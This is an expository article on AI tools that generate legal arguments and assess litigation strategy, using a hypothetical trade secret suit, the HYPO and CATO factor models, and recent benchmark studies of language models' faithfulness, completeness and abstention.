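# AI systems that suggest legal arguments and evaluate litigation strategies

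## What the systems do and the law a reader needs

AI systems that suggest legal arguments and evaluate litigation strategies help people decide how to conduct a lawsuit. Given a description of a dispute, such a system may list the arguments each side could raise, find court decisions that support them, estimate how the case will end, or compare options such as settling and going to trial. Many rely on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often with a database of court decisions or court records. Their users include lawyers, companies, insurers, investors in lawsuits and people who have no lawyer.

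### A trade secret case from complaint to trial

In a hypothetical but ordinary dispute, an engineer leaves a company that makes industrial sensors and joins a competitor. Her former employer sues her after discovering that she copied calibration files to a personal drive in her last week. *Key Takeaways* (Hubert and Pritt, 2026) attributes the current rise in trade secret suits largely to employees who move straight to competitors. In *Tracking Trends in Trade Secret Litigation*, LexisNexis counted more than 1,500 such suits in US federal courts in 2025, a record.

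The company is the plaintiff and the engineer is the defendant. The company's claim, the legal ground on which it seeks relief from the court, is that she misappropriated a trade secret. The plaintiff must prove each part of a claim. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, codified in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The company must also show misappropriation, for example that the engineer acquired the files through theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. If it succeeds, the judge may order her to stop using the information and to pay damages, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if she acted willfully and maliciously.

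A defence is a reason why the claim should fail. The engineer might argue that her new employer arrived at its sensor by reverse engineering, which is lawful under the Act. She might argue that the company left the files open to every contractor and so took no reasonable measures to keep them secret. Or she might argue that the company sued too late, since the limit is three years from when it discovered the taking or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

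Each side backs its arguments with authority, meaning a statute, a rule or an earlier court decision. An earlier decision that a court must follow, or may find persuasive, is a precedent. The engineer's lawyer might cite *United States v. Liew*, a 2017 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined* quotes that decision for the rule that an employee's personal skills, talents or abilities are not trade secrets. A federal trial court in California must follow the Ninth Circuit on a point of federal law, but one in Virginia need not, because Virginia is in the Fourth Circuit. If the engineer cites a case in which an employee won after taking only what was in her head, the company's lawyer will try to distinguish it by arguing that it does not govern because the facts differ in an important way, namely that this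 engineer copied files.

The suit then passes through stages, which U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, describes in a guide for journalists. The plaintiff files a complaint, and the defendant generally has 21 days to file an answer setting out her defences. Before answering, she can file a motion to dismiss, a request that the judge end the case at the outset, for instance because the complaint states no claim that the law recognises. If the judge denies the motion, discovery usually follows, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may then request summary judgment, a decision without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires a trial and that the law clearly favours that side. At trial, a jury or a judge alone resolves the remaining disputes, and the plaintiff must show that its version is more likely true than not. The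 parties can settle at any point, ending the dispute by agreement, often for a payment and usually without an admission of fault.

Few cases reach trial. According to Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten*, which draws on LexisNexis data for 2023 to 2025, 65% of federal trade secret cases ended in a likely settlement, 15% in a win for the claimant, 4% in a win for the defendant and 15% in a procedural step such as a transfer to another court. The settlements are only "likely" because parties often keep them out of the public record. Among cases that got that far, the median time to summary judgment was 796 days and the median time to trial was 1,124 days.

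### What a party could say and what it should do

A system suggests an argument by finding something a party could say to the court. For the engineer, a useful suggestion would pair a proposition ("the company took no reasonable measures to protect these files") with the facts and authority that support it. Some research systems use factors, which are typical fact patterns that strengthen one side's position on a given kind of claim. A lawyer can judge whether the suggested argument is legally sound and whether the system left out a better one.

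Evaluating a strategy means working out what the party should do next, given the likely results, the cost and how much risk the party can bear. The answer depends on facts that aren't in any precedent, such as how much money the engineer has and whether she can keep her new job while the case continues.

A disagreement between two appeals courts shows how much suggesting an argument can differ from evaluating a strategy. If the complaint describes the secret only as "proprietary calibration methods", an obvious argument for the engineer is that the company has not identified its secret precisely enough. In July 2025, as Mondaq recounts, the Fourth Circuit held that a plaintiff must identify the secret with "sufficient particularity" in the complaint to survive a motion to dismiss. A month later the Ninth Circuit held that whether the secret is identified with sufficient particularity is a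 question of fact, best left to summary judgment or trial. The engineer's argument may therefore end the case within months in Virginia, while in California it is just as legitimate but may not help her until she has paid two years of legal bills.

Even in Virginia, winning the motion may not end the engineer's dispute with the company. A judge can dismiss a case "without prejudice", which allows a later filing, according to the U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*. The company could then refile with a fuller description of its secret, using the motion she paid her lawyer to write to see what was missing.

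Suppose the motion costs $40,000 and has a 40% chance of ending the case for good, and that if it fails she will spend another $300,000 on the way to summary judgment. Her expected legal bill is $40,000 + 0.6 × $300,000 = $220,000, leaving aside any damages. If the company offers to drop the suit for $100,000 and a promise not to use the files, settling costs less on average, even though the argument is good. If the motion instead has an 85% chance of success, her expected bill falls to $85,000, which is less than the settlement. She might still settle, because she would have a 15% chance of a $340,000 bill that she might not be able to afford.

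The odds of winning change as a case proceeds. In *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025), the consulting firm CRA reviewed trade secret cases that ended in the first half of 2025. Judges decided 34 of them before trial, and claimants and defendants each won half. Another 20 went to trial, and claimants won 16. The trial figure is a poor guide for the engineer in her first month, because it covers only claims that had survived earlier motions and had not settled. An adviser who gives her a single "chance of winning" has to say which stage of the case it applies to.

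### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. This often produces good legal prose, but it does not guarantee that a case named in the answer exists. The research survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as inherent in current models. Hallucination is the output of facts or authorities that are false or absent from the source, and in court filings it has appeared as invented authorities. The model's built-in knowledge also stops when its training ends, so a ruling from last month is missing unless someone supplies it. If the engineer asks a bare chatbot for her chances and it replies "65%", it has generated that number in the same way as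 the rest of its text, without counting similar cases.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a document collection before writing. The software typically divides court decisions into passages and indexes them by their words or by a numerical representation of their meaning. When a lawyer types a question, the software finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer that cites them, so a reader can check the cited decisions. This method makes the model less likely to invent material and lets it use recent law. It still fails if the search misses the governing precedent or the model misreads a relevant passage.

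An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use other software. Liu and colleagues identify planning, memory and tool use as the abilities that distinguish agents from a model on its own. An agent asked to assess a motion to dismiss for the engineer might break the job into parts, search a case-law database, look up the assigned judge's rulings on earlier motions, draft the argument, and send the draft to a second model for criticism. In the tests Liu and colleagues review, which cover systems from 2025 and earlier, agents did well at searches with a clear target and at drafting from templates. They did worse when testers removed or altered key facts, and often failed to adjust their reasoning. This weakness matters for legal advice because one changed fact can reverse the answer.

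### The tools and the people who use them

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, are the easiest to get. A user can ask one for arguments, a forecast and an assessment of a settlement offer in the same conversation. According to a Thomson Reuters survey reported by NY Daily Record (2026), 55% of law firms use general-purpose AI tools.

Legal research assistants connect a language model to a legal database or to the documents in a case. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long sold citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, which show how later courts have treated a decision. Newer companies now compete with them. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a citator and a brief checker in Filevine's AI platform, LOIS, which the company's chief executive claims perform at least as well as the two older products. Everlaw, whose software searches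 and organises evidence, lists early case assessment and preparation for motions and trial among the software's uses.

Litigation analytics tools start from court records. LexisNexis describes its product Lex Machina as a database of filings from which software and human reviewers extract motion outcomes, verdicts, damages and lawyers' names. A lawyer can use it to look up how often a judge grants summary judgment in trade secret cases. Lex Machina (2026) also claims in its publicity that customers can "anticipate the behaviors and outcomes that different legal strategies will produce". A competitor, Pre/Dicta, claims 85% accuracy in predicting rulings on motions to dismiss, according to *Predictive Justice AI Influence*. That figure is hard to evaluate without knowing how often judges grant such motions.

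Small samples are a more common problem. Los Angeles litigator Nathaniel Haas, interviewed in the Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026), warned that a judge's record on a type of motion has limited value when it rests on a handful of cases or on dissimilar ones. If a judge has granted three of four such motions, one more denial lowers the grant rate from 75% to 60%.

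Most case simulators so far are research systems. Their builders assign language models the roles of lawyers, judges or mediators and let them argue a case. Liu and colleagues describe AgentCourt, in which simulated lawyers debate each other; SimCourt, which follows the procedure of Chinese criminal courts; and AgentMediation, which runs a civil mediation in five stages. They caution that nobody has adequately established how closely such role-play matches real practice. They also say they could not verify vendors' claims about commercial legal products in general.

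Lawyers took up these tools quickly. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals, conducted in September and October 2025, in which nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work. All 40 of the large firms that gave details to Bloomberg Law for *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) had AI tools made specifically for law. Use of analytics depends more on firm size. In Lex Machina's own survey of 207 law firm professionals, 86% of those at firms with more than 50 lawyers used analytics, compared with 44% at smaller firms. English regulators have approved a law firm built around AI, and Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that the firm has won a case.

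A company's in-house lawyers decide whether to sue and how much to spend, and they can use AI to check the advice of the firm they hire. LexisNexis also markets its trade secret analytics to insurance professionals, for valuing claims and planning settlements. Litigation funders pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. Hausfeld's *Part 4*, an article by a law firm that represents claimants, suggests that predictive tools could help funders screen cases faster, but warns that incomplete or biased data may mislead them. Self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer, are the least able to spot a bad suggestion. The tool they have is probably a general chatbot, because makers sell the specialised products mainly to firms and companies.

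In the first quarter of 2026, Law.com Compass, a legal-industry research service, asked AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms whether AI could accurately predict the results of legal cases. Bardash reports in *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* that 62% said yes, with some limitations, 17% said the tools were not accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. These shares total 100%, so no one gave an unqualified yes. The survey measured opinions of the forecasts rather than their accuracy, and litigators at large may be more doubtful than the respondents, who were in charge of AI at their firms. Bardash also found that lawyers use predictions more often to confirm their thinking about strategy, or to find holes in it, than to calculate the odds of winning.

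## Generating arguments from facts and precedents

Programs constructed legal arguments long before language models existed. Kevin Ashley and his doctoral supervisor Edwina Rissland first described the most influential one, HYPO, in 1987. It dealt with US trade secret law. Ashley later moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO, a program that taught law students to distinguish precedents. Much of the current research on language models and legal argument comes from the same university and still uses CATO's description of trade secret law.

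### How a case becomes a set of factors

Cases that look unrelated can be legally similar. Bench-Capon (2017), in *HYPO'S Legacy*, recalls a line of decisions that treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car because each had a hidden danger. A program that matched everyday descriptions would miss this similarity. HYPO instead compared its 33 cases on 13 dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can range from favouring one side to favouring the other. The dimension for security measures, for example, had eight points, ranging from minimal measures, which most favoured the defendant, to non-disclosure agreements with employees, which most favoured the plaintiff.

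CATO replaced dimensions with 26 factors and had 148 cases. Each factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all with short definitions. In the engineer's case, because she took development files with her, an analyst would probably record F7 (brought-tools), which favours the company. If someone could work out the calibration method by taking a sensor apart, the analyst would add F16 (info-reverse-engineerable), which favours the engineer. If her new employer had done so, F25 (info-reverse-engineered) would apply too.

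Factors are easier to compare than dimensions, but coding a case with them can settle a question the parties still dispute. In Bench-Capon's mapping between HYPO and CATO, factor F6 (security-measures) covers every point on HYPO's scale except the lowest. Suppose the sensor company protected its files with a password but gave the password to every contractor. An analyst using CATO's list would record F6, which favors the company, and the coding would leave out the engineer's argument that this was too little protection.

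HYPO ranks precedents by the dimensions they share with the current case. One precedent ranks above another only if it shares every dimension the other shares and at least one more, so a higher count is not enough. In Bench-Capon's example, a 1979 Massachusetts dispute about blind rivets, the precedent *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the dispute and *Automated Systems* shares two. Neither outranks the other, because the three do not include both of the two. The plaintiff can therefore cite *Space Aero*, which the plaintiff won, and the defendant can answer with *Automated Systems*, which the defendant won. The program does not have to decide how much each dimension matters, but the rule leaves ties that a lawyer has to break.

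### A three-step argument in full

HYPO laid out its arguments in three steps, called "3-ply" in the research papers. The plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant distinguishes it and cites a counterexample, and the plaintiff replies. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) gives three cases small enough to show the whole exchange. In the current case, the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement, but the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff waived confidentiality.

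| Factor | Favours | Current case | Plaintiff's precedent | Defendant's precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 bribe-employee | Plaintiff | – | Yes | Yes |
| F4 agreed-not-to-disclose | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | – |
| F5 agreement-not-specific | Defendant | Yes | – | Yes |
| F12 outsider-disclosures-restricted | Plaintiff | – | – | Yes |
| F16 info-reverse-engineerable | Defendant | – | Yes | – |
| F23 waiver-of-confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | – | – |
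| Winner | | Undecided | Plaintiff | Defendant |

The plaintiff first cites the precedent in which the plaintiff won. In both cases the defendant agreed not to disclose the information (F4), so the plaintiff argues that the current defendant should lose as well. The plaintiff can add that the earlier plaintiff won even though competitors could have reverse engineered the information, a weakness that the current case does not have.

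The defendant now needs differences, but only some of them help. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, state the rule exactly. A difference is a distinction if the precedent has a factor that favours its winner and the current case lacks it, or if the current case has a factor that favours the precedent's loser and the precedent lacks it. That gives the defendant three distinctions:

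- The earlier defendant bribed an employee (F2), and this one did not.
- This agreement was vague (F5).
- This plaintiff waived confidentiality (F23).

The defendant cannot use F16, which is also a difference between the cases. The plaintiff in the precedent won despite that weakness, and the current plaintiff does not have it, so F16 only makes the precedent stronger for the plaintiff. The defendant then cites the other precedent, in which the agreement was also vague and the defendant won.

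In the reply, the plaintiff can use only one factor to distinguish the defendant's precedent. The current defendant agreed not to disclose the information (F4), and the earlier defendant did not. The other three differences all help the defendant. The earlier defendant won despite having bribed an employee (F2), despite the plaintiff's limits on disclosures to outsiders (F12), and without the waiver that the current defendant can cite (F23).

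Besides comparing lists of factors, CATO could identify which differences matter, using a hierarchy in which factors support broader concerns and those concerns bear on one of five legal issues. Bribery and deception, for example, both suggest that the defendant used questionable means. A side downplays a distinction by pointing to another factor that supports the same concern. If the current defendant had obtained the information by deception (F26), the plaintiff could answer the point about bribery by saying that both defendants used questionable means. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) adds that one factor can stand in for another only if they share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and that a closer ancestor makes the answer more persuasive. Here the plaintiff has no such factor, since F4 concerns the agreement and not how the defendant got the information, so the defendant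 can emphasise the missing bribe.

The waiver weakens the plaintiff's case more. Bench-Capon explains that in CATO's hierarchy, a waiver of confidentiality cancels an agreement not to disclose (F4), which leaves the case with no express confidentiality agreement. F4 is the plaintiff's only link to the favourable precedent and the only way to distinguish the unfavourable one. The plaintiff's argument would therefore probably fail, even though it has the right form and relies only on facts in the materials.

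A lawyer would also ask how the defendant's precedent can contain a vague agreement (F5) without an agreement (F4). Zhang and colleagues generated their cases by computer, which can produce odd combinations.

Because the rules are exact, a short program can compute the right answer, and researchers can check language models against it. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* reports such a test of six models from 2025, using 253 pairs of cases with four factors each. All six found every distinction. The five models trained to reason at length correctly judged whether a side could emphasise or downplay a given distinction in 65% to 92% of pairs. But they found the complete set of significant distinctions, those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay, in only 11% to 34%. One missing or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. In one error, a model called a factor significant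 because it overlooked a second factor that supported the same issue by another route. Current models may do better. Developers can also avoid the problem by having the model read the cases and using ordinary code to compare them.

### From a client's file to a draft

A language-model system can start from ordinary documents. It extracts the facts, identifies the issues, retrieves authorities, drafts arguments for each side, then criticises and revises the drafts. The builder's choices at each stage affect what the lawyer reads.

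**Extracting facts.** The system can write a free summary or fill in a template. *Argumentation and Judgement Factors* (Ali, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of Indian insurance disputes, used a template with ten headings, including the facts both parties accept, the points they dispute and each side's arguments. A template makes cases comparable and exposes gaps, but a free summary is more likely to keep a fact that no heading anticipates, such as a message in which the engineer's manager told her to back up her files at home. For precedents, the system can first cut the court opinion down to the judge's analysis and conclusion, a section that a client's own file lacks. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024) used a model to do this. Compared with an expert's selection in 103 cases, the extracts kept 97% of the relevant factors on average.

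A system can identify issues from a fixed list, such as the elements of a claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That list ensures that the system considers whether the company took reasonable measures to protect its secret, but it also limits the system to issues someone thought of in advance. Ali and colleagues instead took the issues from the parties' points of disagreement, which keeps the work on what is contested. They had finished judgments to work from, whereas in the first month of the engineer's case the parties have not yet said what they disagree about.

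Searching for authorities by similarity of meaning works on any collection, but it can return passages that resemble the query in legally irrelevant ways. Searching by shared factors shows why each case was retrieved, but it covers only cases that someone has coded. SPIRE, a system that Rissland's group built in the 1990s, combined the two methods by finding the closest cases in a small coded collection and using their text to search a much larger uncoded one. The results should also include material for both sides. Ali and colleagues left the retrieved factors out of the prompt when all of them favoured one party, because a one-sided selection would bias the model.

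**Drafting for each side.** A system can draft arguments from the facts alone or from both the facts and the arguments lawyers have already made. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of simulated judges, tested both. Each model wrote five arguments per side for 15 disputes, once from the facts and the legal question, and once with the parties' real arguments added. The researchers assume that the real arguments include the best ones, because leading lawyers typically litigated the cases. That is a reason to give them to the model when they exist, as on appeal. They don't exist at the start of a suit, and even later, a draft from the facts alone may contain a point that the briefs missed.

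One model can write both sides' arguments in a single pass, which takes less compute, or each side can have its own agent. Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, compared the two approaches using four models. Separate agents used more of the available factors with every model, though the gain ranged from less than one percentage point to almost six.

A model that reviews its own draft may repeat its mistakes, so many designs use a separate critic that answers a narrower question. In Ali and colleagues' system, the writer invents a scenario, such as a missing ignition key after a car theft, and names the party it favours. The critic sees only the scenario and must name the party itself. The critic also checks simpler items, the basic concepts that matter in a type of dispute. Ali and colleagues estimate that it raised the share of valid concepts from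 53% to 79% in vehicle insurance. It was too strict with scenarios, and reviewers found that about half of a sample of 100 it had rejected were valid. A critic this strict could remove an unusual argument that a lawyer would want to use.

The system can discard what the critic rejects or send it back for revision with the critic's reasons. Discarding is simpler and leaves no doubtful repairs in the result. Ali and colleagues sent rejected items back, and about a third of the basic concepts accepted for vehicle insurance had been repaired. Each extra round costs money and gives the model another chance to add something unsupported, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

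### Combining factors with language models

Researchers have tried three ways to keep factors while reducing the manual work or the errors. In the first, language models discover the factors. Gray and colleagues used US decisions on whether police had reasonable suspicion to detain a driver for drug trafficking. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the judges' analysis from 50 cases and asked it to propose factors. They supplied the cases ten at a time because models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs. A person who did not know this area of law then merged and refined the proposals. In a parallel version, a language model did the refining under the same instructions.

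To judge the lists, Gray and colleagues used each one to code cases and predicted the outcomes from the coding. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When Llama 3 did the coding, the human-refined list scored 0.56 and 0.46 under two prediction methods, compared with 0.52 and 0.61 for a list made by experts. When GPT-4o did the coding, the human-refined list scored about 0.3. Lists refined by a language model scored between 0.08 and 0.36. The test set was a fifth of at most 173 cases, so small gaps mean little, but with Llama the human-refined list had a fairly large advantage over the fully automatic version.

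The discovered lists also contained legal mistakes. All of them included the officer's training and experience, which judges mention constantly in these cases but which bears on whether to believe the officer, not on whether the driver is suspicious. However, one list contained a plausible factor that the experts' list lacked, the use of disguise, which the model had taken from a Pennsylvania case about boxes in Christmas wrapping paper.

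Ali and colleagues had a model generate factors from its general knowledge as well as from documents. For vehicle insurance alone, they accepted more than 16,000 scenarios, each with a favoured party. Four of the researchers, who had backgrounds in computer science, reviewed a sample and judged about 90% to be correct, compared with 72% for the 176 factors from their version of Gray and colleagues' method. Even if they were right, a list of that size would contain some 1,500 errors, and no lawyer could read through it as a student could read CATO's 26 factors.

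The second approach leaves the past cases uncoded. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called AAM-CBR, which builds on a formal method that starts from a default outcome and checks whether past cases count against it. In the paper's example, a person applies for a credit card, and the default is rejection. In one past case, the bank rejected an applicant with a limited credit history. In another, it approved an applicant who had a limited credit history and insufficient income but a long, stable employment record. The new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approved case does not count against the default because it contains factors that the new one lacks, so the method predicts rejection.

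AAM-CBR assigns a language-model agent to each past case. The past cases stay in ordinary prose, so a person has to code only the new case into factors. Each agent receives those factors and checks whether they cover everything in its own case. If they do, the agent returns the factors present in its case, and ordinary code runs the argument. Otherwise it returns nothing, which keeps the contents of irrelevant cases private. This could help a law firm whose best precedents are confidential settlements in its files.

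The researchers tested the framework on synthetic credit card applications and scored whether it reached the same result as the formal method would with perfect coding. They compared it with putting all the cases into a single prompt, with and without instructions on how to argue. With GPT-4o, rejection as the default and six factors in the new case, AAM-CBR was right 24% of the time and the single prompts 54% and 64%. With ten factors, AAM-CBR was right 98% of the time and the single prompts 18% and 28%. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows. But the test had only ten possible factors, so when a new case has all ten, every past case is relevant and the agents don't have to work out which ones are. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant, and the agents too often said that others were. A real lawsuit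 is closer to the six-factor test, since no dispute contains every factor on the list.

The third approach keeps CATO's factors and adds agents that review each draft. In Zhang and Ashley's design, a language model drafts the three-step argument one step at a time. A second agent, the Factor Analyst, compares the draft with the coded cases, flags factors that the cases do not contain and signals the system to stop if they provide no basis for an argument. A third, the Argument Polisher, makes the draft clearer and more persuasive without adding facts. If either reviewer finds a serious problem, the first model revises the draft once and both check it again. A full argument can therefore take 18 calls to a model, compared with one for the simplest design.

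Zhang and Ashley tested the design on computer-generated sets of three cases, each containing a current case and two precedents, with 90 sets for each of three situations. In arguable sets, each side had a suitable precedent. In mismatched sets, each precedent had been decided against the side meant to cite it. In the remaining sets, the current case shared no relevant factor with either precedent. The researchers defined the right response in the last two situations as abstention, meaning that the system produces no argument.

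| Model | Share of factors used, arguable sets: single agent → with reviewers | Abstention, mismatched sets | Abstention, no shared factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% → 90% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% → 89% | 0% → 92% | 0% → 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% → 94% | 0% → 88% | 6% → 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90% → 97% | 1% → 92% | 0% → 42% |

Instructions alone were much less effective. A single agent with a longer prompt telling it to abstain when it had no basis for an argument abstained in at most 18% of the sets in either situation. The reviewers also reduced hallucination. When the cases shared no factors, GPT-4o-mini's invented or misplaced factors fell from 22% to 8% of the number of real ones. But even with reviewers, GPT-4o argued in 87% of the sets that provided no basis for an argument.

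The high abstention rates for mismatched sets are harder to interpret. In Zhang and Ashley's example, the plaintiff in an earlier case won even though the agreement there was also vague. One of HYPO's standard replies is to cite such a case to show that the weakness is not fatal. A lawyer might want to see that argument, but a system that abstains would not produce it.

### What explicit factors offer and what they cost

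When an argument is built from explicit factors, a lawyer can inspect each step. In the three-step example, the plaintiff's lawyer can see that the whole argument depends on F4, look up the waiver and decide whether it covered the information in dispute. If the analyst coded the waiver wrongly, the lawyer can remove F23 and run the comparison again. A fluent paragraph from a language model may contain the same weakness, but the lawyer has to find it herself.

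The main drawback is that people must do the coding by hand. According to Gray and colleagues, legal scholars analyse hundreds of cases to list the factors for a new area of law. Each list covers only one area, so CATO's factors will not help if the sensor company also claims that the engineer infringed its copyright. Lists also become outdated as judges recognise new patterns. HYPO and CATO both predate the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and HYPO was based on earlier case law and the Restatement of Torts, a summary of that law.

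Language models may already encode some of the information that coders supply. Zhang and Ashley's 2026 study found that a simple classifier could detect all 26 factors almost perfectly from the internal states of three small models as they processed short, computer-written passages. A classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result does not establish that the models represent the legal concepts behind the wording. In the smallest model, the best single internal signal for F16 (someone could have reverse engineered the product) was also the best one for F25 (the defendant did reverse engineer it), but the engineer's defence depends on F25.

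## Judging whether a suggested argument is sound and the list complete

Suppose a system suggests the engineer argue in her defense that her new employer reverse engineered the sensor. Her lawyer can check whether the argument is faithful to the materials, since the file may show only that someone could take the sensor apart, not that anyone did. The lawyer can also check whether the argument uses everything that helps the engineer, such as laboratory notes from the new employer, and whether it answers the company's best point, which is that she left with its calibration files. The lawyer can also consider whether she should make the argument at all, because she should not if the new employer never examined one of the company's sensors, even if the system writes the argument well.

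### Faithfulness, completeness and abstention

When a case is a list of factors, a program can score much of this. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in May 2025 on computer-generated trade secret disputes. Each dispute was a triple, meaning a current case and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. The model under test wrote a three-step argument. Another model, GPT-4.1, then listed the factors that the argument attributed to each case, and the researchers compared that list with the real one. They used three measures:

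- Faithfulness = 1 − (invented factors ÷ factors in the triple). A real factor attributed to the wrong case counts as invented.
- Completeness = factors cited for the right case ÷ factors in the triple.
- Abstention rate = the share of triples offering no basis for an argument in which the model declines to write one.

The small triple in the previous section has nine factors, counting repeats across cases. Suppose a draft cites six of them correctly and leaves out the waiver (F23), the outsider restrictions (F12) and the possibility of reverse engineering (F16). It also claims that the current plaintiff had security measures (F6), which the materials do not mention. The draft's faithfulness is 1 − 1/9 = 88.9%, and its completeness is 6/9 = 66.7%.

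Each omission lowers this draft's score by the same 11.1 points, although the waiver probably defeats the plaintiff's case and F16 matters much less. The faithfulness score can be too high for a short draft, because it divides by the number of factors in the materials rather than the number of claims in the draft. A draft with one real factor and one invented factor would also score 88.9%, even though half of its claims are false.

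Zhang and colleagues ran three tests with 30 triples each. In the first, they prompted the model for a standard argument. In the second, they swapped the order of the precedents, so the model had to identify which one helped which side. In the third, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, and the prompt instructed the model to report this and stop. The table gives faithfulness and completeness for the first test and abstention for the third.

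| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.4% | 77.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4% | 64.6% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96.5% | 69.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 91.4% | 72.6% | 23.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.7% | 61.4% | 56.7% |

In the second test too, the models rarely invented facts (faithfulness stayed above 90%) but often left out facts they had been given (completeness ranged from 49.6% to 76.6%). GPT-4o-mini's 97% is misleadingly high because the model cited so few factors, and roughly one in 15 of those it did cite was wrong.

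The third test produced errors that fact-checking would miss. When models should have stopped and did not, most of the factors they cited were real. GPT-4o's argument, for instance, relied on the defendant's invasive techniques and deception. Both were in the current case, but neither precedent shared any factors with it. The DeepSeek model's reasoning included the rule that it should stop if the cases shared no factors, but then listed two factors as shared.

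These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang and Ashley later tested four of the same models, and with a single agent, completeness was 77% for GPT-4o-mini and 93% for Maverick. They allowed answers of up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the earlier study had limited most models to 500. The higher limit may explain part of the difference between the studies, though neither study tested that. But GPT-4o's abstentions fell, from 26 of 30 triples in the first study to none in Zhang and Ashley's when it was given a basic prompt. A vendor's abstention rate is therefore of little use without the instructions and cases used to measure it.

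Newer models have superseded all eight models, and nobody appears to have published the same three tests on models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from outside law. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that models still tend to answer when the text they receive is insufficient, and that larger models are not reliably better. The Olmo model family instead abstained too often. That error also matters in law, because advocates sometimes ask a court to extend the law beyond any precedent.

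A perfect score on all three measures would not make an argument legally sound. In the small triple, the plaintiff's case and the favourable precedent share a factor, so the test counts the dispute as arguable even though the waiver probably cancels that factor. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the proposition in that court, at that date and at that stage of the case. If the engineer's case is in a California federal court, a draft could accurately quote the Fourth Circuit's ruling on identifying trade secrets and still mislead her, because the Ninth Circuit has held otherwise.

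Some automatic checks cannot catch this mistake. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) grades an answer as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted by the legal text shown to the model. The grader is told not to use outside legal knowledge, so if the search missed the Ninth Circuit's decision, it could rate the engineer's misleading draft as fully supported.

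### Whether the other side has an answer

A list of differences between two cases needs further checking, because the opponent can downplay some of them. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) uses CATO's hierarchy to identify the significant distinctions, which are those the opponent cannot downplay.

One factor can bear on several concerns, so one side may emphasise a distinction under one concern while the other side downplays it under another. The distinction then does not count as significant. Links in the hierarchy are either strong or weak. A factor with only a weak link to a concern does not effectively support it if a factor for the other side has a strong link to the same concern. To get the right answer, a model has to follow every path upwards from each difference and check for a substitute.

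One model misjudged a difference between a current case and a precedent that the defendant had won. The products were identical in the current case (F18) but not in the precedent, and the model classified this as a significant distinction for the plaintiff. It failed to account for the earlier defendant's use of invasive techniques to get the information (F22), which supports the same issue by another route. If a plaintiff relied on the model and argued in court that identical products set the current case apart, the defendant could reply that the earlier plaintiff had comparable evidence and still lost.

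Extended reasoning clearly improved Qwen3's results. The version that uses it judged individual distinctions correctly in 79% of pairs of cases and found every significant distinction in 34%, the best result of any model. The version without it scored 30% and 0%.

Models also used more tokens on answers they got wrong, which is where the paper's title comes from. When judging individual distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. This doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since harder cases probably need more of it. The model that used the most tokens on the complete sets also did best on them. But a lawyer should not take a long chain of reasoning as a sign that the answer is reliable.

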